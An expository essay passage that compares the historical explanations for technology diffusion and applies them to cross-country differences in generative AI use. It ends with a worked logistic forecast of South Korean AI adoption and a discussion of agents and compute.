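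Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg have done the best-known work on culture as a barrier to diffusion. Populations that separated long ago have had more time to develop different languages, habits and beliefs. Spolaore and Wacziarg estimate the time since separation from differences in genes that have no known effect on behaviour, and they don't argue that these genes affect whether people use machines. *Long-Term Barriers to the International Diffusion of Innovations* (2012) compares how much each pair of countries uses a range of technologies.

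What matters in their theory is how far each country is from the technological leader, which in recent times is the United States:

relative distance between A and B = |distance from A to the leader − distance from B to the leader|

Suppose countries A and B are each 10 units from the leader, but in different directions, and country C is 2 units from it. A and B may have little in common, but they should find it similarly hard to learn from the leader and so use similar technology. Their relative distance, which is the difference between their distances from the leader, is 0, while the relative distance between A and C is 8. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that relative distance predicts differences in technology better than the direct distance between two countries does. This supports the idea of a barrier to learning, because if countries used different technology simply because their cultures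 differed, the gap would depend on direct distance.

Their earlier paper, *The Diffusion of Development* (2009), found that the link between distance and income grew stronger during the nineteenth century, after Britain industrialised, and later weakened. We would expect this pattern if countries culturally close to Britain copied it first and others followed. It also means the barrier delayed adoption but did not prevent it.

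Genetic distance has the same weakness as other measures of culture, in an extreme form, because it could reflect almost anything that separates distant populations, including trade routes, colonial rule, climate and prejudice. The economists Douglas Campbell and Ju Hyun Pyun found that the link between genetic distance from the United States and income disappears after adjusting for distance from the equator and for whether a country is in sub-Saharan Africa. Spolaore and Wacziarg had adjusted for many features of geography, but the result evidently depends on which features are included. We can reasonably expect people to learn faster from those who share their language and habits, but we can't use genetic distance to measure how much faster.

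Spolaore and Wacziarg's work on birth control within Europe makes a better case for culture. *Fertility and Modernity* (2022) found that smaller families spread from France after 1830, and reached regions sooner if their languages were closer to French. England was richer and more industrial, so income alone would have made it the more likely place to start. Having fewer children required little new equipment, but couples had to go against what their churches and parents expected. Language may therefore matter more for the spread of a change in private behaviour than for the spread of a machine that pays for itself.

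Economic and social explanations can both be right about the same technology. For hybrid maize, a more productive kind of seed, conversations with neighbours help to explain why one Iowa farmer planted it before another, and profit explains much of the difference between Iowa and Alabama. In the early 1940s the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities. Most had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours' experience did more to persuade them to plant it. The economist Zvi Griliches compared whole states in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Farmers in Alabama began about ten years later than those in Iowa, largely because seed companies first bred varieties for the places where they could sell the most. Farmers also switched faster where the gain in yield was worth more.

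### Which outcomes each explanation predicts best

Incentives predict adoption best, particularly when a cost changes suddenly and people already know about the machine. English farmers adopted threshing machines within a couple of decades when workers became scarce, and nothing suggests that they first had to change their minds about technology. The evidence supports Allen's theory less well as an account of invention, since Meikle had built his thresher before the navy took the labourers away.

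Mokyr's explanation is best at predicting where people could build, repair and improve complicated machines. The English mechanics and the French subscribers both support it, although they are evidence for the role of knowledge more than of belief. There is still little evidence that a belief in progress was decisive for the original inventions.

Culture in the narrower sense is most likely to explain how intensively people use a technology. Schooling in devout French districts is a good example, and language may have had a similar effect on the spread of birth control. But a difference that remains unexplained is not necessarily cultural. In the case of Clark's mills, Wolcott later found an incentive that explains part of the remaining difference.

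These tests don't settle whether Pomeranz is right about coal. Distance to a coalfield didn't predict where textile mills grew, but his claim is about whether growth could have continued for a century without coal, which can't be tested by comparing English counties in 1831. The tests also provide little evidence about the competition argument, which concerns countries over long periods. War did speed up the spread of threshing machines in England, but by a different route from the one Dafoe describes. Farmers bought them because they were short of workers, not because the government thought the machines would help defeat France.

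## How AI use differs between countries, and why

New figures on AI use appear every few months, whereas historians had to trace the spread of threshing machines through newspaper advertisements. The best known are Microsoft's estimates of the AI user share, which is the share of people aged 15 to 64 in a country who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 18.8 percent worldwide, 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 33.0 percent in the United States.

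The American figure is surprisingly low. Americans have had ChatGPT in their own language since its release, and most can easily afford it, so price and access are poor explanations. Microsoft's estimation method may partly explain the low figure.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. They start with Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data, and count how many of these people visited sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Microsoft's own Copilot. They leave out anyone active for less than 90 minutes a month. Then they adjust for how many people in the country have a computer or tablet, and add an estimate for phones:

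AI user share = *d* + *kd* − (*d* × *kd*)

Here *d* is the share of people who use AI on a computer, and *k* is the ratio of phone traffic to computer traffic across the whole web. The last term avoids double-counting people who use AI on both.

Microsoft's estimates of AI use assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their browsing, which Misra and colleagues admit is difficult to validate. If Microsoft observes that 20 percent of people use AI on a computer in each of two countries, its estimates for them can still differ. If phones carry half as much web traffic as computers in the first country, its AI user share is 20 + 10 − 2 = 28 percent, subtracting the 2 percent who use AI on both devices. If phones carry one and a half times as much traffic as computers in the second, its share is 20 + 30 − 6 = 44 percent. The 16-point difference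 comes from the assumption about phone use, since the observed computer use is the same.

Microsoft makes another adjustment where few Windows users share their data, as in parts of Europe. If a country's sharing rate is half the world average, its estimate gives equal weight to its own data and the world's average AI use. This lowers the estimates for rich countries by different amounts. If Germans share less data than the French, for example, Germany's estimate will be closer to the world average even if people in both countries use AI equally. Microsoft also has to assume that people with Macs use AI as much as people with Windows computers, which matters most in countries where Macs are common, such as the United States.

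China is the largest gap in the data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, where people use domestic ones such as Doubao and DeepSeek, often on phones. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or about 43 percent of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Its method differs from Microsoft's, and the government likes to report success, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be ranked together. But if the Chinese figure is even roughly right, AI use is about as common in China as in South Korea.

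The AI user share also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day, so it doesn't measure how much each person uses AI.

### The figures for 2026

The figures up to March come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026), except those for France, Japan and the United States, which come from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

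| AI user share, percent | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| France | 40.9 | 44.0 | 47.8 | nearly 50 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Japan | about 17 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
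| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

The figure for the Emirates is doubtful because nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of whom work as builders, drivers or cleaners. Either AI use there has spread far beyond offices, or the estimate is too high.

Microsoft says the gap in AI use between the "Global North" and the "Global South", its terms for richer and poorer countries, is widening. The gap did grow in percentage points, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the share of people using AI was 1.75 times as high in the North as in the South at the start and 1.78 times as high at the end, so use grew at nearly the same rate in both. Forecasts based on the percentage-point gap would be quite different from forecasts based on the ratio.

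Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a different measure, a usage index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of working-age people. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index*, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, South Korea 3.7, the United States 3.6, France a little under 2 and India 0.27. Countries with 1 percent higher income per person had about 0.7 percent higher use per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income per person would use Claude about 60 percent more per person.

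The index covers only one company's product, and programmers' heavy use of it probably raises Israel's score. But it measures how much people use Claude as well as how many do, and it doesn't depend on who has Windows. It also reverses the order of France and the United States.

### Is France really ahead of the United States?

Surveys of workers match Anthropic's ranking of countries. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same questions. In January and February 2026, 43 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent of the Europeans. Among the European countries, the share was highest in Britain, at 36 percent, and lowest in Italy, at 26 percent, with France and Germany also near the bottom.

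The surveys found an even larger gap in how much people used AI. Americans spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using it, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in France, Germany and Italy.

Microsoft's figure for France doesn't seem to be explained by people using AI at home instead of at work, because Bick and colleagues found that Americans were also ahead in use outside work, by 11 to 41 percent depending on the country. Their figures for use at work in France are within four points of those from an official European household survey. Denmark is another odd case. It is 22nd in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter, well below Norway, even though Danish firms are among the most likely in Europe to use AI.

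The surveys also have weaknesses, since they recruit people online and miss AI that people use without noticing, such as summaries in search results. Still, Anthropic's index and the worker surveys both put the United States ahead of France, even though they measure different things. Microsoft's figures are probably good enough to distinguish Singapore from India, and to follow one country over time, since its method stays the same. They aren't reliable enough to rank rich countries that are ten or fifteen points apart.

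### Income and internet access

Income explains more of the worldwide pattern in AI use than any other factor. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks by income and their ranks by share of people who use AI. This is partly a result of their method, because their estimate of AI use rises with the number of computers per person, and richer countries have more computers. But Anthropic's index, which doesn't use computer ownership, also rises with income.

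Much of the gap comes from people who aren't online and so couldn't use AI whatever they thought of it. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Among internet users, 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in early 2026. Counting only internet users reduces the North's lead from almost 80 percent to about 30 percent. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to digital skills, which are also less common in the South.

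Income predicts AI use much less well among rich countries. Most of them had user shares between 25 and 45 percent in mid-2025, with little relation to income, and the United States was below what its income would predict. Comparing the United States with Western Europe is a good test of other causes because the price of ChatGPT is nearly the same in both. Both have the free version, and the standard subscription costs about 20 dollars or 20 euros plus tax.

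### Language

Early chatbots were much better in English than in most other languages. In a study cited by Henseke, the economists Liu and Wang compared web traffic across countries in 2024 and found that AI use was related to English fluency, as well as to digital infrastructure, education and the share of young people.

Models have since improved a great deal in other languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 70 percent of questions correctly in English and 50 percent in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 89 percent in English and 80 percent in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft thinks the improvement in other languages is one of the main reasons twelve of the fifteen countries where use grew fastest between mid-2025 and early 2026 were in Asia.

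The explanation is plausible for Japan and South Korea but fits the rest of the list less well. The list includes Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where most people can use Russian, a language that models already handled well. Countries that start from a low level can also have high percentage growth after adding few users. If language were the main barrier, Japan should have caught up by now, but its user share in the second quarter was still below that of the United States and far below South Korea's.

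### Employers

Bick and colleagues have the best evidence on why rich countries differ. They first asked how much of the gap with the United States comes from Europeans having different jobs, ages and education. For each European country *e*, compared with the United States *u*, they split the gap into two parts:

gap = (*X*ₑ − *X*ᵤ) × *b*ᵤ + *X*ᵤ × (*b*ₑ − *b*ᵤ)

*X* is the share of workers of each type, and *b* is how much more likely that type is to use AI. The first part is the gap we would expect if Europeans used AI at the same rates as similar Americans. For example, university graduates are about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers. If 50 percent of American workers and 40 percent of Italian workers had degrees, this difference alone would create a gap of 2.5 points.

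The average gap was 10.9 points, and differences of this kind explained 6.1 of them. Industry, occupation and firm size mattered more than age, sex and education. Accounting for them all eliminated Sweden's gap, meaning that Swedes use AI about as much as Americans with similar jobs do, but it didn't reduce Britain's gap at all.

Adding whether employers encourage workers to use AI raised the explained part of the gap above 95 percent in five of the six European countries, and to 67 percent in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80 percent of the average gap. Among workers whose employers offered no AI tools or training, 47 percent of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 percent of those who were not. Providing tools had a smaller effect, and training had none after controlling for tools and encouragement. About 42 percent of American employees got both encouragement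 and tools, compared with 17 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy.

Managers more often encouraged workers to use AI in firms that tie pay and promotion to performance and deal with poor performers. These practices may be why American firms are ahead, but workers in such firms were no more likely to use AI than other workers with the same encouragement, tools and training. Performance pay apparently raises AI use because managers tell workers to use AI and buy it for them, not because workers seek it out on their own.

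These results don't prove that encouragement causes AI use. A manager may start to encourage AI because half the office already uses it, and someone who uses it every day is more likely to remember being encouraged. Encouragement is also so closely related to use that a correlation between them is unsurprising. We still need to know why American managers encourage AI use more.

The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?*, which summarises the study, concludes that the gap may not be an inevitable result of geography or culture. That is fair if culture means the attitudes of ordinary workers, because little of the gap is left for those attitudes to explain. But managers' beliefs are also part of culture, and a habit of rewarding individual performance could come from them. It could also come from labour law, since firms that can't easily dismiss people have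 less reason to measure each person's work.

In earlier research on computers, American multinationals in Europe scored higher on management than other firms there, and American firms got more out of computers largely because they were better managed. Their European branches hired local staff under local law, much as New England's cotton mills hired Greeks and Poles. So these management practices seem to depend more on the firm than on the country, and other firms could presumably copy them.

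Henseke gives workers a larger role. In face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 people in 35 European countries in 2024, 12 percent said they used generative AI for their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. People in jobs that AI could help with were more likely to use it if they had degrees, did more abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run. Workplace size did not affect how likely they were to use it. The two studies may describe different stages of adoption. In early 2024 many users were trying AI on their own, and by 2026 more employers had bought licences and told people to use them.

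The gap already has some economic effect. Workers estimated that AI saved 2.3 percent of all working hours in the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 percent in the European countries. Most of the difference comes from how many people use AI, since American users reported saving only slightly more time each than European users did.

### Government policy

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' high AI use to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and use by government. The United Arab Emirates, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Singapore both fit this description. But looking only at the leading countries can't show that policy caused their high adoption. Denmark came first in the United Nations' 2024 ranking of online government, yet Microsoft ranks it behind 21 other countries in AI use.

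Timing is a better test of what drove AI use in China. The cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy in August 2025, but the number of users had already grown from 249 million to 515 million by then. Most of that growth came in the first half of the year, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot nearly as good as the best American ones. Misra and colleagues also saw a sharp rise in use after that release. A good free product probably did more than the plan to increase use, at least at first.

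Governments can block a product more quickly than they can promote one, but the block doesn't always last. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for most of April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians began using tools that hide their location. China's controls have lasted much longer, but China also had firms that could build a substitute.

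### Do optimistic countries use AI more?

A 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling firm Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Yet the share of people who use AI is much higher in rich countries than in poorer ones, which suggests that optimism doesn't lead directly to use.

Higher income makes AI easier to use and also seems to go with more worry about it, so it is fairer to compare countries with similar incomes. The following table does this using the 2024 round of the Ipsos survey, which asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

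| | Say AI has more benefits than drawbacks, 2024 | AI user share, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 36% | 42.1% |
| United States | 39% | 31.3% |
| France | 41% | 47.8% |
| Germany | 47% | 31.1% |
| Canada | 40% | 37.3% |
| Britain | 46% | 42.2% |

The more optimistic country has the higher user share in only one of the three pairs, Canada and Britain. Microsoft's ranking of rich countries is unreliable, but the worker surveys don't support optimism as an explanation any better. American workers use AI more than workers in any of the European countries surveyed, and Americans are among the least optimistic people in the Ipsos data. In Thailand, 77 percent of people saw more benefits than drawbacks, yet the user share was below 31 percent.

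These comparisons are too few to show that attitudes have no effect. In poorer countries, Ipsos mostly reaches people who are online, educated and living in cities, so it may overstate how optimistic the rest of the population is. Attitudes may also matter more within a country, where a worried person can avoid AI while a colleague uses it. But knowing which of two rich countries likes AI more is very little help in predicting which uses it more. What people tell a pollster about AI and society may have little to do with whether they ask it to check an email. Experiments on public opinion test whether such views can be changed, not whether they affect use.

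### South Korea's rise as a test

Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's user share rose from 25.9 to 40.6 percent. The country passed the United States and climbed from 25th place to 12th.

Other sources also show AI use rising in South Korea. A Bank of Korea survey found that 66.5 percent of workers used generative AI in August and September 2026, up from 51.8 percent in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *AI adoption rises among South Korean workers but productivity gains are limited* (2026). Nam (2026), in *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea*, reports that ChatGPT had 18.76 million monthly users there in October, 43.8 percent more than a year earlier. South Koreans are also unusually willing to pay. 오 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 결제는 세계 2위인데…韓 AI 사용률은 왜 12위일까*, notes that the country has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States.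 Several of the countries it outranks have far more people.

Beliefs that children learn from parents and teachers can't have changed enough in a year to explain this, and neither can income or internet access, since nearly all South Koreans were already online. Several other things did change:

- In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became a craze.
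- In August it released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, and Microsoft says ChatGPT use surged afterwards.
- In October Kakao put ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk, the messaging app that almost everyone in the country uses.
- A government elected in June made it a national goal to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, writes that Microsoft gives similar reasons for growth across Asia, including national strategies, infrastructure, better local-language models and consumers' readiness to try AI.

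Most of these are changes in incentives. A chatbot that writes good Korean is worth more to a Korean at the same price, and one inside a familiar app takes less effort to try. The changes came too close together to tell how much each contributed. Models improved in both Korean and Japanese, and use rose by more than 45 percent in both countries over the year, compared with about 25 percent in the United States, which suggests that language mattered. People also copy one another, as the craze for pictures shows, so some things learned socially can spread in weeks.

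Culture may still have affected how strongly South Koreans responded. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16 percent of South Koreans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with half of Americans. That attitude predated most of the rise, so it can't explain the timing, but it may have made people less reluctant to use the product once it improved. South Korea was also one of the first countries where most homes had broadband, and countries that adopted one technology early have often been quick to adopt its successor.

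Japan is a problem for the cultural part of this account. Japanese people also worry relatively little about AI. In 2023 only 23 percent told Ipsos that it made them nervous, the lowest share in that survey. Income per person is similar to South Korea's, and models now work well in Japanese. Yet in mid-2026 the share of people using AI was 16 points lower in Japan than in South Korea. Japan could simply be a few years behind, or its employers may encourage AI less. Comparing Japanese and Korean workers, as was done with Americans and Europeans, would help explain the gap.

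### What people use AI for

Countries differ in what people use AI for, as well as in how many people use it. Nam reports that people in poorer countries use AI more for learning and building skills, while those in richer countries use it more for shopping, looking things up and getting feedback. Similarly, Anthropic found in January 2026 that coursework made up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, while personal tasks made up a larger share in richer ones.

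The greater use of AI for learning in poorer countries could reflect a greater respect for education, but a simpler explanation is that different people use AI there. Where few people have computers or office jobs, students are likely to be a large share of AI users. As more adults start using AI, schoolwork should become a smaller share of use even if students use it as much as before. If respect for education were the reason, adults in poorer countries would still use AI for learning more than adults of the same age and occupation in richer countries.

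Countries also differ in how often people delegate whole tasks to the model instead of working through them with it. Anthropic's September 2025 report found that users in countries with low Claude use were more likely to delegate, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks. The reason may be culture, experience or the type of person who tries Claude first. But the share of conversations in which people simply told Claude to do a task rose from 27 to 39 percent worldwide in about eight months. Better models evidently changed people's habits in that time, so the differences between countries may not last.

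Political institutions have a clearer influence on how governments use AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. Local police bought more of the technology after protests, and its use made later protests less likely. The firms that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for ordinary customers. The government's fear of unrest sped up innovation, whereas the Ottoman sultans in Coşgel and colleagues' model restricted printing because it threatened their legitimacy.

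In a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. These countries have very different cultures, but their rulers share an incentive to control unrest. Language models have added new ways to use AI for surveillance. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media.

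Democracies vary in how freely they let police use live facial recognition. The European Union has restricted its use by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes, while London's police use it openly and often. Rich democracies may differ from one-party states less in whether the police have the technology than in whether courts, voters and newspapers can limit its use.

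### Studies that use national culture scores

Some researchers test the role of culture more directly by correlating AI adoption with national scores for cultural traits. They most often use scores developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who began with surveys of IBM employees around 1970. One of his measures is uncertainty avoidance, or how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous situations. One would expect countries that score high on it to be slower to use AI.

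Among the countries in Microsoft's top 25 for early 2026, support for the prediction comes almost entirely from Singapore, which has an extremely low uncertainty avoidance score of 8 and a very high AI user share. The correlation between uncertainty avoidance and user share is about −0.4 with Singapore included and about −0.1 among the other 22 countries. Both figures leave out the two Gulf states because their scores are less reliable. France scores 86 and Denmark 23, yet Microsoft estimates that the French use AI much more than the Danes.

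Hofstede's framework now has six measures, so a researcher who tries them all has about a one in four chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation by luck, if the measures are unrelated to each other. The measures, especially individualism, are also related to income. Neighbouring countries have similar scores, which is why Voth warns against counting twenty European countries as twenty separate cases. A study of thirty countries can't separate the effect of individualism from those of wealth, good internet access and large firms. Other studies ask a few hundred students in two countries whether they intend to use AI, but intentions are a poor guide to use, and students aren't typical of either country.

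So these studies add very little evidence. A much better test would compare employees of the same multinational in different countries, with the same AI tools and the same instructions from head office. If employees in Paris and Singapore still used the tools very differently for the same work, culture would be a much more likely explanation.

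## Forecasting AI adoption in a country: a worked example

A practical way to forecast AI use in South Korea is to explain as much of it as possible with income, internet access and language, then look at what governments and employers are doing, and only then ask whether culture accounts for the rest. Almost any difference between two countries can look cultural if these other causes aren't checked first. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether Mokyr or Allen was right about the eighteenth century.

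### Choose what to forecast

"AI adoption" can mean very different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three estimates for businesses. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 percent of the American firms in its data paid for an AI product in September. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of American firms, found in the spring that 19.8 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks.

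All three figures could be accurate. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's data don't cover free tools or show whether anyone uses the paid ones. But a forecast that "adoption will reach 60 percent" would already be true on McKinsey's measure and very bold on the Census Bureau's.

The example here uses Microsoft's AI user share, which is better for following one country over time than for ranking rich countries.

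### Work out what is left to explain

The simplest baseline for AI adoption in a rich country is the average for other rich countries. Nam reports that adoption in the Global North was 28.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. About 90 percent of people there are online, so roughly 28.8 ÷ 0.9 = 32 percent of internet users used AI. Nearly all South Koreans are online, so 32 percent is a reasonable baseline for South Korea. The actual figure was 40.6 percent, almost 9 points higher.

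The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a baseline of about 25 percent. Comparing the two dates shows whether a country's gap is stable:

| | Gap from baseline, first half of 2025 | Gap from baseline, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | less than 1 point above | 9 points above |
| United States | 1 point above | 1 point above |
| Japan | 8 points below | 7 points below |

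This baseline is crude. With data on more countries, a forecaster could estimate the effects of income and language separately. The forecaster would then probably expect more use in the United States, because the early models worked best in English.

The next step is to adjust for policy and management. A forecaster can at least list what changed while the gap was opening, even without worker surveys like Bick and colleagues' that show how much employers encourage AI use. Some causes of South Korea's rise, such as better Korean-language models, should last. The craze for AI-generated pictures may fade, though, and there is no reason to expect a new one every year.

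A gap is worth calling cultural only if it survives these adjustments and is stable. South Korea's is not stable, because it hardly existed in early 2025. Japan's is a better candidate, since it barely changed while the models improved a great deal in Japanese. But a consistent measurement error can also produce a stable gap. If Japanese people use AI on their phones more than Microsoft assumes, its estimate will be too low every quarter. The case for culture would be much stronger if the gap lasted several more years, appeared in worker surveys too, and remained between people with similar jobs and similar encouragement from their employers.

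### Fit a curve to South Korea

The baseline shows where a country stands, but a forecast also needs a rate of change. The use of a new technology often follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, faster growth in the middle and slow growth again as few non-users remain. The standard version is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling *K*, the highest share that will ever use the technology:

share after *n* quarters = *K* × *R* ÷ (1 + *R*), where *R* = *R*₀ × *g*^*n*

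*R* is the ratio of people who use AI to people who don't yet but eventually will. *R*₀ is that ratio at the start, and *g* is the factor by which it grows each quarter.

Microsoft estimates that South Korea's share rose from 37.1 percent in March 2026 to 40.6 percent in June, one quarter later (Microsoft and 조, 2026, *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*). The table shows two versions of the curve. In one, everyone of working age could eventually use AI, and in the other, 30 percent never will, perhaps because they dislike it or think it wrong to rely on it.

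| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in March 2026 | 37.1 ÷ 62.9 = 0.590 | 37.1 ÷ 32.9 = 1.128 |
| Ratio in June 2026 (*R*₀) | 40.6 ÷ 59.4 = 0.684 | 40.6 ÷ 29.4 = 1.381 |
| Growth factor per quarter (*g*) | 0.684 ÷ 0.590 = 1.159 | 1.381 ÷ 1.128 = 1.225 |
| Ratio after 4 quarters | 0.684 × 1.159⁴ = 1.23 | 1.381 × 1.225⁴ = 3.11 |
| **Share in June 2027** | **55%** | **53%** |
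| Ratio after 12 quarters | 0.684 × 1.159¹² = 4.0 | 1.381 × 1.225¹² = 15.7 |
| **Share in June 2029** | **80%** | **66%** |

So a cultural limit changes the forecast by only 2 points in June 2027, but by 14 points in June 2029. The 2-point gap is less than the likely error in the data. If the March figure were wrong by half a point in either direction, the forecast without a limit would range from 53 to 57 percent. Two people who disagree completely about Korean culture should therefore make nearly the same forecast for next year, and next year's figure won't show which of them is right.

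This is an illustration, not a serious forecast, because a logistic curve can be drawn exactly through any two rising points below the ceiling. We can't use earlier data to tell which ceiling is right either, because the curves, extended back to June 2025, give 27.5 and 26.6 percent, both close to the true figure of about 26. As the essay *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify* points out, early failure and early success look the same on a logistic curve.

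Countries further along the curve are more informative about the ceiling. The United Arab Emirates went from 70.1 to 73.3 percent in the same quarter. If that estimate is right, 70 percent isn't a limit everywhere. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, its growth factor was 1.17, slightly higher than South Korea's. Singapore went only from 63.4 to 64.3 percent, a factor of 1.04. If Singapore's growth stays that slow for another year while the models keep improving, a ceiling well below 100 percent will look much more likely, at least there. The forecaster would then have to find out who the remaining non-users are. Some may object to AI, and others may have no use for it in their jobs.

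### Why the method may fail for transformative AI

Counting users made sense when using AI meant asking a chatbot questions. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one person can run several at once. Suppose two firms each have 100 employees, of whom 40 use AI. In the first firm, those 40 use it to correct their emails. In the second, they direct agents that do as much work as another 200 people. Both firms have a user share of 40 percent, and the second firm's share could stay at 40 percent even as it ran many more agents.

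A forecaster could instead count the work that agents complete, but it would be hard to fit an S-curve to that count because, unlike the number of users, it isn't limited by the size of the population. Spending and computing use are easier to measure than completed work, though Benaich warns that paying for a tool or generating more text with it is evidence of activity rather than value.

Agents also make computing power more important, because one working all day needs far more of it than a chatbot answering a few questions. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site's computers could draw, and sales figures to estimate which chips it held. They estimated that the site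 could do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

Comparing one pair of sites isn't enough to measure the gap between two countries, since China could have many medium-sized data centres. But chip production also suggests that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

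Microsoft's measure tracks the share of people who use AI, so it would not show this difference. Hundreds of millions of people in China use chatbots, and the country could match the American user share while its firms ran far fewer agents. Asking about access to computing power, as Pomeranz did about coal, would then be more useful than asking about attitudes. If computing power became scarce, its owners could keep it for their own agents, and countries that rent capacity abroad might lose access.

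The third problem is that AI may supply the skills whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies, such as those of the mechanics who mended threshing machines. A capable agent could install software, find out why it isn't working and teach people to use it. A shortage of skilled workers would then delay AI much less than it delayed steam engines, and forecasts based on earlier adoption lags would overestimate the delay. AI would help less with obstacles such as medical licensing, where an agent can explain how to apply but can't make the regulator grant a licence.

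People who expect a long delay often cite electrification, which took decades to raise productivity much. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that is a good comparison but gives equal weight to two others: the boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the boom from computers in the 1990s and 2000s, which faded early. A forecaster could use these precedents to predict a long wait, steady growth or a short burst, so the forecast depends largely on which one they choose. Even if AI spreads slowly at first, that won't show that it resembles electricity in other ways, because, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, a slow transformation can still be of a different kind from earlier ones.

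### Slow diffusion or fast?

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI could be as important as electricity, but expect its economic effects to take decades. They use "normal" to mean that people can understand AI as they do other powerful technologies and can keep control of it.

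Their argument depends on separating steps that people often treat as one. Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review new scholarship, gives the example of law firms. Developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. A better model directly speeds up only the first step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion further, into people learning to use AI and organisations or laws changing to suit it. They think the second is much harder to predict. They point out that air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of the delay is well known.

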